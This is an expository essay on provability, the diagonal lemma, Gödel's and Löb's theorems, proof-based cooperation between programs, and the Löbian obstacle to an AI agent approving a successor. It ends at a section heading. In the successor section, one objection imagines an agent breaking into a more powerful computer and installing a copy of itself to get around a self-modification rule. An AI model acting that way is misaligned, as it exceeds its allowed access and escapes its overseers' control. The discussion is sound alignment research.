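Some formulas that have nothing to do with proof also satisfy all three conditions. Oberhoff's example is x = x. T proves ⌜φ⌝ = ⌜φ⌝ for every φ, so D1, D2 and D3 all hold. But reading this formula as "x is provable" would count every sentence as provable. A builder must therefore also check that Prov(⌜φ⌝) is true of the ordinary numbers exactly when T proves φ.

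### The diagonal lemma

The diagonal lemma states that for every formula θ(x) there is a sentence G such that T ⊢ G ↔ θ(⌜G⌝). So whatever property of codes the builder can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code has the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* proves the lemma by substituting a formula's own code into it:

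1. Let δ(x) be the formula ∃y (Sub(x, x, y) ∧ θ(y)). It expresses that θ holds of the code we get by substituting the numeral for x into the formula with code x.
2. The formula δ(x) has a code of its own, whose numeral is ⌜δ⌝. Let G be the sentence δ(⌜δ⌝), which is ∃y (Sub(⌜δ⌝, ⌜δ⌝, y) ∧ θ(y)).
3. We made G by substituting the numeral for δ's code into δ, and this is the operation that Sub(⌜δ⌝, ⌜δ⌝, y) describes. Its output is therefore the code of G.
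4. Substitution is computable, so T proves that y satisfies Sub(⌜δ⌝, ⌜δ⌝, y) exactly when y = ⌜G⌝.
5. T therefore proves G ↔ ∃y (y = ⌜G⌝ ∧ θ(y)), and the right-hand side reduces to θ(⌜G⌝).

This is not circular because, as Luo and Xu point out, we first write the formula, then compute its code, and only then substitute the code.

Self-reference alone causes no problem, as a simple example shows. Let θ(x) be ∃z (x = z + z), so that G is equivalent to "the code of G is even". In base 16, a code is even exactly when the number of its last symbol is even. G ends in a closing bracket, so G is true if the bracket's number is even and false if it is odd, and T can determine which by calculation.

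The philosopher W. V. Quine did the same thing in English. He took the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" and wrote it twice in a row, first inside quotation marks and then without them, which makes a sentence that amounts to a claim of its own falsehood. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* includes this among its examples. The sentence refers to itself without using "this sentence" or "I", because it describes how to make a sentence and following that description produces the same sentence. The quoted phrase corresponds to ⌜δ⌝, and the unquoted phrase to δ.

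Programs that print their own text work in the same way. Here is one in Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The variable s holds a template. The expression `s % s` inserts a quoted copy of s at `%r` and turns `%%` into a single percent sign, so the output is exactly the program's own text. The template corresponds to δ, and the quoted copy to the numeral ⌜δ⌝. A longer program could compute its own text this way and then count the characters instead of printing them, which would correspond to applying θ.

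The comparison is limited because the program reproduces itself exactly, whereas G contains instructions for computing its own code, not the numeral for that code.

Oberhoff proves the lemma directly in terms of programs. Let D be a program that takes the code of a program f and returns the code of the sentence θ(f(⌜f⌝)). When D runs on its own code, it returns the code of θ(D(⌜D⌝)). T can prove this result, so θ(D(⌜D⌝)) is the sentence the lemma requires.

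Saitou and Noguchi also prove a version for several sentences at once. For any two formulas θ₁(x, y) and θ₂(x, y), there are sentences G₁ and G₂ such that T proves both G₁ ↔ θ₁(⌜G₁⌝, ⌜G₂⌝) and G₂ ↔ θ₂(⌜G₁⌝, ⌜G₂⌝). So two agents that reason about each other's sentences raise the same problems as one agent that reasons about its own.

### The liar and Tarski's theorem

Suppose that a formula True(x) satisfied the truth schema, so that T proved True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence L with

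T ⊢ L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝)

The truth schema for L gives T ⊢ True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Together with T ⊢ L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), this yields L ↔ ¬L, so T is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including 0 = S0. A consistent T therefore has no formula True that satisfies the schema for every sentence. When T is the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, the same reasoning gives Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of true sentences. Adding True as a new symbol doesn't avoid the contradiction if the schema must cover every sentence of the enlarged language, because the liar sentence L is one of them.

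We can also see the result with a grid, an approach Yanofsky traces through many paradoxes. We can list all formulas with one free variable as A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, and draw a grid in which row m, column n holds the truth value of Aₙ(m). Swapping true and false along the diagonal gives a new column that differs from column n at row n, for every n, so it isn't in the grid and no formula defines it. But if truth were definable, "Aₓ(x) is not true" would be a formula with exactly these values.

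The argument depends only on the swap changing every value, as it does with true and false. A popular reply to the liar is that the sentence is neither true nor false but meaningless, which adds a third value. Yanofsky then uses a swap that sends true to false and sends both false and meaningless to true. This swap also changes every value, so the same paradox returns for the sentence "this sentence is false or meaningless".

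Arithmetic can still define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. If every quantifier in a sentence has a bound, a program can work out whether the sentence is true. A Σ₁ sentence is true if some numbers make the part after its ∃ quantifiers true. "x codes a true Σ₁ sentence" can therefore be written as a Σ₁ formula, since it means that such numbers exist, along with a calculation that confirms them. Each further alternation between ∃ and ∀ raises the level by one, and each level has its own truth formula. The negation of the Σ₁ truth formula generally isn't Σ₁, so the liar sentence built from it is not among the sentences the formula covers, and no contradiction follows. A builder can therefore give an agent a truth predicate for all sentences up to some level, but there are infinitely many levels and no single formula covers them all.

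### Gödel's unprovable sentence

Provability, unlike truth, can be defined by a formula, Prov(x), so applying the diagonal lemma to ¬Prov(x) gives a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) rather than a contradiction.

If T proved G, then by D1 it would prove Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence it would then prove ¬G as well. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G.

To show that T doesn't prove ¬G either, we need a little more than consistency. If T proved ¬G, it would prove Prov(⌜G⌝), the sentence that some number codes a proof of G. But G has no proof, so for each particular number, T proves that it doesn't code a proof of G. Gödel called a theory ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property but also proves, for each particular number, that it lacks the property. Such a theory may be consistent, but it can't be true of the ordinary numbers. So if T is not ω-inconsistent, it proves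 neither G nor ¬G, which is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

G is also true if T is consistent, because G is equivalent to the claim that G has no proof in T, and it has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding that some truths have no proof at all, because another theory can prove G, if only by adding it to T as an axiom. That larger theory has its own provability predicate and therefore its own unprovable sentence.

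Adding ¬G instead produces a theory that is consistent but ω-inconsistent, a failure that a builder could encounter in practice. An agent with the axiom ¬G never contradicts itself, yet it asserts that T proves G. A search for that proof runs forever, because only infinitely large elements of a nonstandard model can code one. A builder can recognize the failure when the agent claims that something exists but every particular candidate fails.

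Real programs can only search for proofs up to some length, and the corresponding bounded sentence behaves differently from the unbounded one. Let f(e) be the result of starting with e and replacing the value v with 2ᵛ, e times over, so that f(2) = 16 and f(3) = 2²⁵⁶. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "no proof of this sentence has a code below f(e)". Saitou and Noguchi show that if T proves no false Σ₁ sentence, this sentence is true and T proves it, but only by proofs with codes of at least f(e). In their coding, a text of n characters has a code of roughly 2ⁿ. At e = 4 the shortest proof therefore needs about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ characters, more than any real program can store, so a search for it fails just as it would if the sentence had no proof.

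### A predicate with the right theorems and the wrong meaning

In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser removed the assumption about ω-inconsistency with a different provability predicate:

Provᴿ(x) = ∃y (Prf(y, x) ∧ ∀z < y ¬Prf(z, neg(x)))

Here neg(x) is the code of the negation of the sentence with code x. A sentence is provable in Rosser's sense if some number codes a proof of it and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. When T is consistent, no sentence has both a proof and a proof of its negation, so Provᴿ is true of exactly the same codes as Prov.

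Let R be a sentence with T ⊢ R ↔ ¬Provᴿ(⌜R⌝), and suppose that T is consistent.

- If T proved R, let n be the code of the proof. T can check that none of the numbers below n codes a disproof. It therefore proves Provᴿ(⌜R⌝), and hence ¬R, which is a contradiction.
- If T proved ¬R, let m be the code of that proof. T can check that none of the numbers from 0 to m codes a proof of R. Any proof of R must then have a code larger than m, and so a disproof with a smaller code exists. T therefore proves ¬Provᴿ(⌜R⌝), and hence R, which is again a contradiction.

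So T proves neither R nor ¬R, and we assumed only that T is consistent.

The second case uses only the fact that T refutes R, so the same argument shows that whenever T proves ¬φ, it also proves ¬Provᴿ(⌜φ⌝). For example, T proves ¬(0 = S0), so it also proves ¬Provᴿ(⌜0 = S0⌝), which looks like a statement that T is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, which the next section covers, T cannot prove ¬Prov(⌜0 = S0⌝), where Prov is the ordinary provability predicate. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) notes that PA proves ¬Provᴿ(⌜0 = S0⌝) for every Rosser predicate.

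This proof gives no evidence that T is consistent. Suppose the builder has added a bad axiom and T proves 0 = S0 by some long argument. The proof of ¬(0 = S0) takes only a line or two, since Q has an axiom that no successor equals 0. If the code of this short proof is smaller than that of any proof of 0 = S0, then 0 = S0 doesn't count as provable in Rosser's sense, and ¬Provᴿ(⌜0 = S0⌝) is true even though T is inconsistent. An agent therefore can't use this statement to show that it is consistent, because the statement can be true even if the agent is inconsistent.

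No Rosser predicate satisfies both of the derivability conditions D2 and D3, because the second incompleteness theorem would apply to a predicate that satisfied all three conditions. D2 seems more likely to fail. φ and φ → ψ might both have proofs that come before any disproof, while the first disproof of ψ comes before its first proof. This could happen only if T were inconsistent, but T can't rule it out because it can't prove its own consistency. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) cites a result by Arai that some Rosser predicate satisfies D3.

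The logician Solomon Feferman described Gödel's first theorem as extensional and the second as intensional. The first requires only that the provability formula pick out the right sentences, while the second also depends on how the formula picks them out. A builder who tests a provability predicate only on examples will never notice that it is Rosser's, because in a consistent theory Rosser's predicate gives the right answer for every example.

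### Proofs that a machine has checked

The definitions of Sub and Prf are long, and a proof of D3 must cover every detail of them. Textbooks usually omit much of this work, so it is well suited to a proof checker.

Natarajan Shankar began this line of work in 1986 with a machine-checked proof of Gödel's first theorem. Russell O'Connor later did the same for arithmetic, but Saitou and Noguchi report that he assumed as axioms several facts that the second theorem needs. Lawrence Paulson proved both theorems without assuming those facts. His version of the second theorem is about hereditarily finite sets (finite sets whose members are also finite sets, and so on) rather than numbers. Popescu and Traytel proved the theorems abstractly, from general conditions on a provability predicate.

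Saitou and Noguchi say that, as far as they know, theirs is the first full machine-checked proof to stay entirely within arithmetic. Their proof of Gödel's first theorem assumes that T contains R₀, that a simple formula recognises T's axioms, and that T proves no false Σ₁ sentence. For the second theorem, T only has to be consistent, but it must contain IΣ₁, a fragment of PA that allows induction for Σ₁ formulas only. They also prove Tarski's theorem, and Rosser's version of the first theorem for consistent theories that contain IΣ₁. They finished proving both of Gödel's theorems in September 2024 without AI-generated code, but used AI assistance for some later proofs in modal logic.

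To show that sentences are provable in IΣ₁, a formal system they had defined inside Lean, Saitou and Noguchi relied on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a theory proves every sentence that is true in all its models. They took an arbitrary model V of IΣ₁, standard or not, and argued about its elements much as a mathematician argues about numbers. Since V could be any model, any sentence they showed to be true in it is provable in IΣ₁, and nobody has to write the derivation. The more direct method was to write out derivations in IΣ₁. For the second theorem, those derivations would have been about yet another formal system, coded inside IΣ₁, and Saitou and Noguchi judged three nested systems hardly practical.

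Weak induction still requires extra work. V allows induction only for properties with a simple enough definition, so each property needs a definition of the right complexity. Aesop, an automated search tool in Lean, finds most of these definitions.

Saitou and Noguchi define terms, formulas and proofs using one general theorem about recursive definitions. The user supplies a rule for making new objects from those already made, such as "join two formulas with ∧". The theorem then yields a formula that picks out everything the rule can make, along with an induction principle for it. D3 becomes the statement that if a Σ₁ sentence is true in V, then V contains an element that fits the description of a proof of it. They still had to write some formulas explicitly, especially the consistency statement, because the second theorem is about one particular sentence. They had not yet checked the truth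 predicates for bounded levels of complexity.

Lean guarantees that the theorems follow from the definitions, but it can't tell whether a formula called "provable" deserves the name. A builder can test for that in several ways:

- **Substitution.** Have T prove the result of a substitution into a small formula, and refute a wrong result.
- **Proof checking.** Take a short proof and a copy with one faulty line. T should prove Prf for the original and refute it for the copy.
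- **Correct extension.** Whenever T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝), look for a number that codes a proof of φ, decode it and run it through an ordinary proof checker. The formula x = x fails this test at once for φ = (0 = S0).
- **Derivability.** Prove D1, D2 and D3 for the actual formula, and don't infer them from examples. If D2 or D3 fails, look for a clause like Rosser's.
- **Consistency.** If T proves ¬Prov(⌜0 = S0⌝), either Prov has the wrong meaning or T is inconsistent.
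- **Diagonal sentences.** Build the sentence equivalent to "my code is even" and compare T's verdict with the parity of the code.
- **Axioms.** Check that the formula that describes T's axioms is Σ₁. Feferman showed that this, with a standard definition of logical proof, is enough for the second theorem to apply to any consistent extension of PA, and it is much easier to check than D3.

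## Deciding how far an agent may trust its own proofs

An agent that can express "I can prove φ" will want to infer φ from that sentence. But by Löb's theorem, its theory T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ only for sentences φ that T already proves. Two programs can use the theorem to cooperate by reasoning about each other, but it also prevents an agent from approving a successor as capable as itself.

### Löb's theorem

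Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H with T ⊢ H ↔ Prov(⌜H⌝). It isn't obvious whether T proves H. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a general theorem:

If T ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

H satisfies the condition, so T proves it.

Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox, which seems to prove any claim we like, such as the existence of Santa Claus. The argument uses a conditional sentence S, whose first half is "S is true" and whose second half is "Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its first half, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which arithmetic can define. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*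 gives the proof in twelve lines, using □φ as shorthand for Prov(⌜φ⌝).

Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula Prov(x) → φ gives a sentence S, and T proves every line below.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | S → (□S → φ) | from 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → φ)) | D1 applied to 2 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → φ) | D2 applied to 3 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □φ) | D2 applied to 4 |
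| 6 | □S → □□S | D3 |
| 7 | □S → □φ | from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 9 | □S → φ | from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □S | D1 applied to 10 |
| 12 | φ | from 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines hold for any φ whatever. Trust comes in only at line 8, and four lines later T has proved φ.

Conversely, if T proves φ, then it also proves □φ → φ, since a conditional follows from its second half. So T proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ.

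### Why a theory cannot vouch for itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves its own consistency, ¬□(0 = S0). Then T also proves □(0 = S0) → 0 = S0, because a conditional is true when its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = S0, so T is inconsistent.

The same reasoning applies to every other sentence. If T proved ¬□φ for any φ, it would prove □φ → φ, then φ, and then □φ by D1, which contradicts ¬□φ. So a consistent T never proves that a sentence has no proof in T. For example, a consistent agent that has proved that the bridge will collapse still can't prove that it will never prove the opposite.

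A builder could try to supply the missing trust by adding the axiom Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ, with Prov still meaning provability in the old T. This gives a stronger theory whose axioms are all true if T's theorems are, but it lacks the soundness schema for its own provability predicate. The builder could use the diagonal lemma to write this schema for the enlarged theory's own predicate, but then the twelve-line derivation works with 0 = S0 in place of φ, and the enlarged theory is inconsistent. Trying the derivation with 0 = S0 is a quick test of any proposal for self-trust.

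A theory's proof of its own consistency is no reason to believe that it is consistent, because an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency. An agent can prove theorems and act on them without ever proving that it is sound. The lack of a soundness proof becomes a problem when the agent has to rely on conclusions that it hasn't derived itself.

### Two programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0, though they could each have had 2 by cooperating.

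If the game's players are programs that can read each other's code, a program can cooperate exactly when the other's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it will then cooperate. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

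A program called FairBot, from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Let two FairBots play, perhaps written by different people in different programming languages. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B "the second cooperates". T can read off from the code that A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. It then reasons as follows:

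1. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), by D1 and D2, since A and B each follow from A ∧ B.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (B ∧ A), from the two programs' code.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

So T proves that both cooperate, and both programs act on that proof. Vladimir Slepnev found the result first, in an unpublished draft.

The programs cooperate because cooperation is the action that requires a proof. If we reverse the rule, each program defects if it can prove that the other defects and otherwise cooperates. The same four steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", then show that both defect. By Löb's theorem, both programs take the action that requires a proof, whether or not it is good for them. Mutual defection under the original rule may look equally stable, because both programs would defect if neither statement had a proof, but the four steps show that both statements have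 one.

FairBot's protection depends on PA being sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which repeats the derivation, states this assumption. Consistency isn't enough. Suppose a FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and meets a program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = S0. The FairBot proves that this program will cooperate, so it cooperates, but the program defects.

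The two FairBots can use different codings, and even different formal systems, as long as the systems share a suitable common part. Barasz and colleagues remark that the FairBot with the false axiom would still cooperate with a FairBot that assumes PA is consistent.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it would score one point more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' improved version, PrudentBot, also checks that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. FairBot passes this check, but only because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. By the argument above, PA can't prove that no such proof exists. PrudentBot therefore makes its second check in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

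### When proof search has a limit

A real FairBot would have to stop searching at some limit, say after checking all proofs of up to k symbols. One might expect two such programs to defect against each other, because a proof that the other cooperates has to show the outcome of a search through all proofs of up to k symbols, yet fit within k symbols itself.

Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* that a Löbian proof can fit within a length limit. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and let φ(k) be a statement about the number k. If the theory T proves □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all k above some threshold, then for every large enough k, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. The proof is short because it reasons about the search through proofs of up to k symbols without carrying it out.

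Critch's result assumed that when T verifies a proof inside itself, the length of the verification is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replace this assumption with a theorem about a specific system, PA with two extra constants that name the actions. They prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument only verifies proofs far shorter than k. They checked the work in Lean using Saitou and Noguchi's library, in about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of them for this bound. Language models wrote most of the code, but the result doesn't depend on trusting them, because Lean checks every proof.

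They also showed that when FairBot, which cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates, meets a program that defects only if it proves that its opponent defects, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. In their system, swapping the names of the two actions turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

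A builder still can't tell from any of this how large k must be. Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists for mutual cooperation but don't compute it. They prove what the programs do instead of running them, because the searches, though finite, would take far too long. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept, which seems about right.

When a search for a proof of at most k symbols fails, T can prove that it fails, since this is a finite check, but that proof may need more than k symbols. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, within k symbols, that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one but defects otherwise. If T is sound, no such proof exists, because finding it would make the program cooperate. The search therefore fails and the program defects. If T had a short enough proof that the search fails, it could also prove within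 k symbols that the program defects, and the search would have found that proof.

So a program can't always prove, within its own limit, what another program does when a search fails. Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, and 9 of the outcomes depend on this. Those outcomes are tied to an open problem about how many symbols a proof in T needs to show that T has no contradiction of length up to n. The proof needs at least n raised to some positive power, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to hold for bounded programs with the right parameters, but one open question is whether two PrudentBots cooperate when all their searches share one limit.

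### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the main problem Löb's theorem causes in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It could hand over to a successor that has more memory and a faster processor but follows the same rule and uses the same T. Handing over is an action, so the agent must first prove in T that handing over is safe.

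The agent can read the successor's code and prove that if the successor takes action b, then □Safe(b). To conclude that b is safe, it needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it already proves Safe(b). So the agent still has to check the successor's actions one by one, which it can't do in advance.

Vanessa Kosoy's post *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* shows that the obstacle can arise without a successor agent. An agent called Lucy learns that another agent, Kurt, has proved a theorem in the same formal system as hers, but she doesn't know how he proved it. She can't conclude that the theorem is true. The obstacle also applies to the agent's own future. In the comments, Kosoy considers someone dropping an anvil on Lucy. Lucy can't justify dodging on the grounds that she would go on to do good things if she survived. She can dodge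 if she proves that a whole sequence of actions beginning with dodging is good, but this covers only the plans she has already worked out.

A reader asked why Lucy can't assume she is sane, as people do. Adding this assumption to her logic as a general axiom produces the inconsistency above. The builder could instead write a special rule for self-modification. Kosoy objects that Lucy might break into a more powerful computer and install a copy of herself there, which has the same effect as self-modification but might not fit the rule's definition of it.

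### Five dollars or ten

Proofs can also mislead an agent about its own action. Suppose it can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it gains. T can prove that U = A. The agent looks for amounts u and v, with u larger than v, such that T proves

(A = 5 → U = u) ∧ (A = 10 → U = v)

The agent takes the five if it finds such a proof, and otherwise it takes the ten. This looks safe because ten is more than five.

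Now let W be the sentence (A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. If T proves W, the agent finds a proof that five is better and takes the five.
2. It then gains 5, so the first half of W is true. The second half is true as well, because its condition A = 10 is false.
3. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □W → W.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves W.

So the agent takes the five. T hasn't proved anything false. The claim that the agent would gain nothing by taking the ten is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent doesn't take it because T proved the claim.

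With a limit on proof length, the bounded theorem gives the same result once the limit is large enough. Below that threshold the agent may find no proof of W and take the ten, so it can pass its tests and then fail when it gets more computing time. An agent that acts on the first proof it finds might also take the ten, if it proves a correct comparison of the payoffs before it proves W. The warning sign is a proof about an untaken action that conflicts with the known payoffs. Here W and U = A together imply that A isn't 10, so the agent has proved that it won't take the ten before making its decision.

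The same thing has happened in published work. Critch and colleagues (2022) described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large limits it defects against everyone. If T proves that the program defects, then T also proves the conditional, because its condition is provably false, and so the program defects. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the program defects, whatever the opponent does.

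One repair has the agent first look for proofs about its own choice. If T proves that A isn't 10, the agent takes the ten, and if T proves that A isn't 5, it takes the five. A sound T then proves neither, because the agent would make either statement false. W would imply that A isn't 10, so T doesn't prove W either, and the agent takes the ten. (With bounded searches, the first search needs a slightly larger limit than the second.) But T now can't prove what the agent will do, which rules out cooperation with FairBot, because FairBot has to prove that its opponent cooperates.

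A commenter on Kosoy's post suggested setting the action by hand in a causal model and tracing its effects, instead of asking what the action logically implies. Kosoy replied that there was no well-defined procedure for describing a computation with such a model.

### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest remedy for the successor problem is to stop requiring a proof of soundness. The agent approves any successor that has the same proof checker and rule for acting. But it then can't approve a successor with a better logic, and it still can't use Kurt's theorem. A commenter on the post *Seeking Collaborators* would accept a similar arrangement, in which the level that governs learning stays fixed while the system underneath it becomes very capable.

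**Weaker successors.** Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₅ can trust proofs in T₄, so it can approve a successor that uses T₄. That successor can approve one that uses T₃, and so on down to an agent that uses T₀, which can't approve any successor. The builder can extend the sequence beyond all the finite stages, but every downward path through it still ends after finitely many steps. Each generation also has a weaker logic than the last, although self-improvement is meant to make agents stronger.

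The builder can also replace the axiom □φ → φ with a rule that infers φ from a proved line □φ. If T proves no false Σ₁ sentence, this rule adds no new theorems, because whenever T proves □φ, □φ is true and φ already has a proof. But the successor argument uses this step under the supposition that the successor takes b, and the rule can't be used there because it applies only to proved lines. Kosoy also objects that T with the rule is a new formal system, and a proof that something is provable in that system calls for a new rule, which creates yet another system, and so on without end.

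**An unspecified number of steps.** Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed keeping the same theory in every generation and weakening the trust slightly. They add a constant κ to the language, which stands for some natural number that the theory doesn't specify. For each sentence φ, they add the axiom that if κ > 0 and the resulting theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. The theory is sound whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If they are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, so the axioms are also true when κ is n + 1.

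Suppose the agent acts only if it can prove that its action leads to no disaster for the next κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the agent checks the first step itself, and by the new axioms, its successor's proofs guarantee the remaining κ − 1. So the agent can approve a successor that uses the same theory, but it proves safety only for some finite, unstated number of steps. The builder also can't add the axiom κ > 0, though it looks harmless, because the theory would then prove the ordinary soundness schema for every sentence that doesn't contain κ, and so would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

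**Degrees of belief.** Löb's theorem concerns what T proves, so it may not apply to an agent that acts on probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who gave no positive result. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties from one generation to the next, for several versions of updateless decision theory.

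Kosoy's evidence logic gives each sentence s an interval of probabilities, from Pmin(s) to Pmax(s). Every piece of evidence puts a penalty on each candidate probability q, and a piece of length l has weight 2⁻ˡ, so shorter evidence counts for more. A proof of s has the penalty (1 − q)² and a disproof has q². The interval consists of the values of q with the smallest total penalty. Suppose T is inconsistent, with one proof of s of length 10 and one disproof of length 12, and ignore all other evidence. The total is

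2⁻¹⁰(1 − q)² + 2⁻¹²q²

which is smallest at q = 0.8. So the logic still gives a usable answer when T proves everything.

The agent counts a proof about the probability of s as evidence for s. A proof that Pmin(s) is at least 0.9 adds a penalty of (q − 0.9)² to each probability q below 0.9 and no penalty to the rest. If that is the only evidence, the probability interval for s runs from 0.9 to 1. If there is also a disproof of s of the same length, the interval shrinks to the single value 0.45. A proof that s is well supported therefore raises the probability of s, but direct evidence against s can still outweigh it.

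One reader doubted that strong evidence of strong evidence for a claim is always strong evidence for the claim. Kosoy answered that the strengths multiply at each step, so indirect evidence is weaker. Kosoy thought the intervals should obey a version of the addition law for probabilities, but hadn't yet checked. Limiting the length of the evidence makes the intervals computable, in time that grows exponentially with the limit.

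### Knowledge as a predicate and as an operator

A builder might decide that provability is the wrong notion and give the agent a symbol for knowledge instead. Two ordinary principles seem safe. What the agent knows is true, and the agent knows whatever it has proved. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that they contradict each other if knowledge is a predicate of codes. Suppose T has a predicate Know(x) with these two properties:

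- T ⊢ Know(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every sentence φ.
- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ Know(⌜φ⌝).

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "the agent doesn't know G", and T proves each of these lines:

1. G ↔ ¬Know(⌜G⌝)
2. Know(⌜G⌝) → G, by the first property.
3. ¬Know(⌜G⌝), since by 1 and 2 knowing G would imply not knowing it.
4. G, from 1 and 3.
5. Know(⌜G⌝), by the second property applied to 4.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The proof doesn't use D2, D3 or any definition of knowledge, so redefining the predicate won't help. Prov avoids the contradiction because it lacks the first property, though it has the second, which is D1.

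Making K an operator also avoids Montague's contradiction. The operator attaches directly to a sentence, as ¬ does, so Kφ contains φ itself rather than the numeral for its code. T can then consistently have the axiom Kφ → φ for every φ and also infer Kφ from a proof of φ. Deleting every K from a proof in T turns each axiom Kφ → φ into φ → φ, and each inference from φ to Kφ into a repetition of the same line. A proof of a contradiction in T would therefore become a proof of a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, so T is consistent if arithmetic is. (Deleting K treats the agent as knowing every truth, which is unrealistic but good enough for a consistency proof.) Montague's argument doesn't apply because it needs the diagonal lemma, which applies to formulas with a variable for a code, and K can't attach to a variable that stands for a number.

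For the same reason, an operator can't express general claims about sentences. An agent with K can assert Kφ → φ for one φ after another, but it can't write the single sentence "everything my successor knows is true". It also can't say that the successor's last conclusion was false, or that the successor knows nothing whose shortest proof is over a million symbols long. Variables that range over propositions would let it state the first claim but not the other two, because propositions have no proofs of a definite length and no place in a list of outputs.

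A truth predicate restricted to arithmetical sentences recovers some of this generality. If True(x) applies only to sentences that contain neither K nor True, the agent can assert ∀x (K True(x) → True(x)), meaning that every arithmetical sentence it knows to be true is true. Montague's sentence causes no trouble because it contains K, so True does not apply to it.

But K can't mean "T proves". The modal logic of provability, called GL, treats □ as an operator and has the axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is Löb's theorem stated inside T. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures every general law about provability that a theory like PA can prove. Saitou and Noguchi finished a machine-checked proof of his theorem in April 2025. Adding the principle □φ → φ to GL makes it inconsistent, even though GL has no codes and no diagonal lemma. Let ⊥ be a contradiction. The new principle gives □⊥ → ⊥,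 and the rule that whatever is proved is provable gives □(□⊥ → ⊥). The GL axiom then gives □⊥, and combining this with □⊥ → ⊥ gives ⊥.

This limits how much an operator can help with the successor problem. A builder can let K stand for the successor's knowledge and give the agent the axiom Kφ → φ without contradiction. But to use the axiom, the agent also has to connect K with what the successor's program does, by a principle such as Prov(⌜φ⌝) → Kφ. If the successor uses the agent's own theory T, including K and its axioms, the two principles give Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ, and by Löb's theorem T is inconsistent.

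## Assigning degrees of truth to encoded sentences

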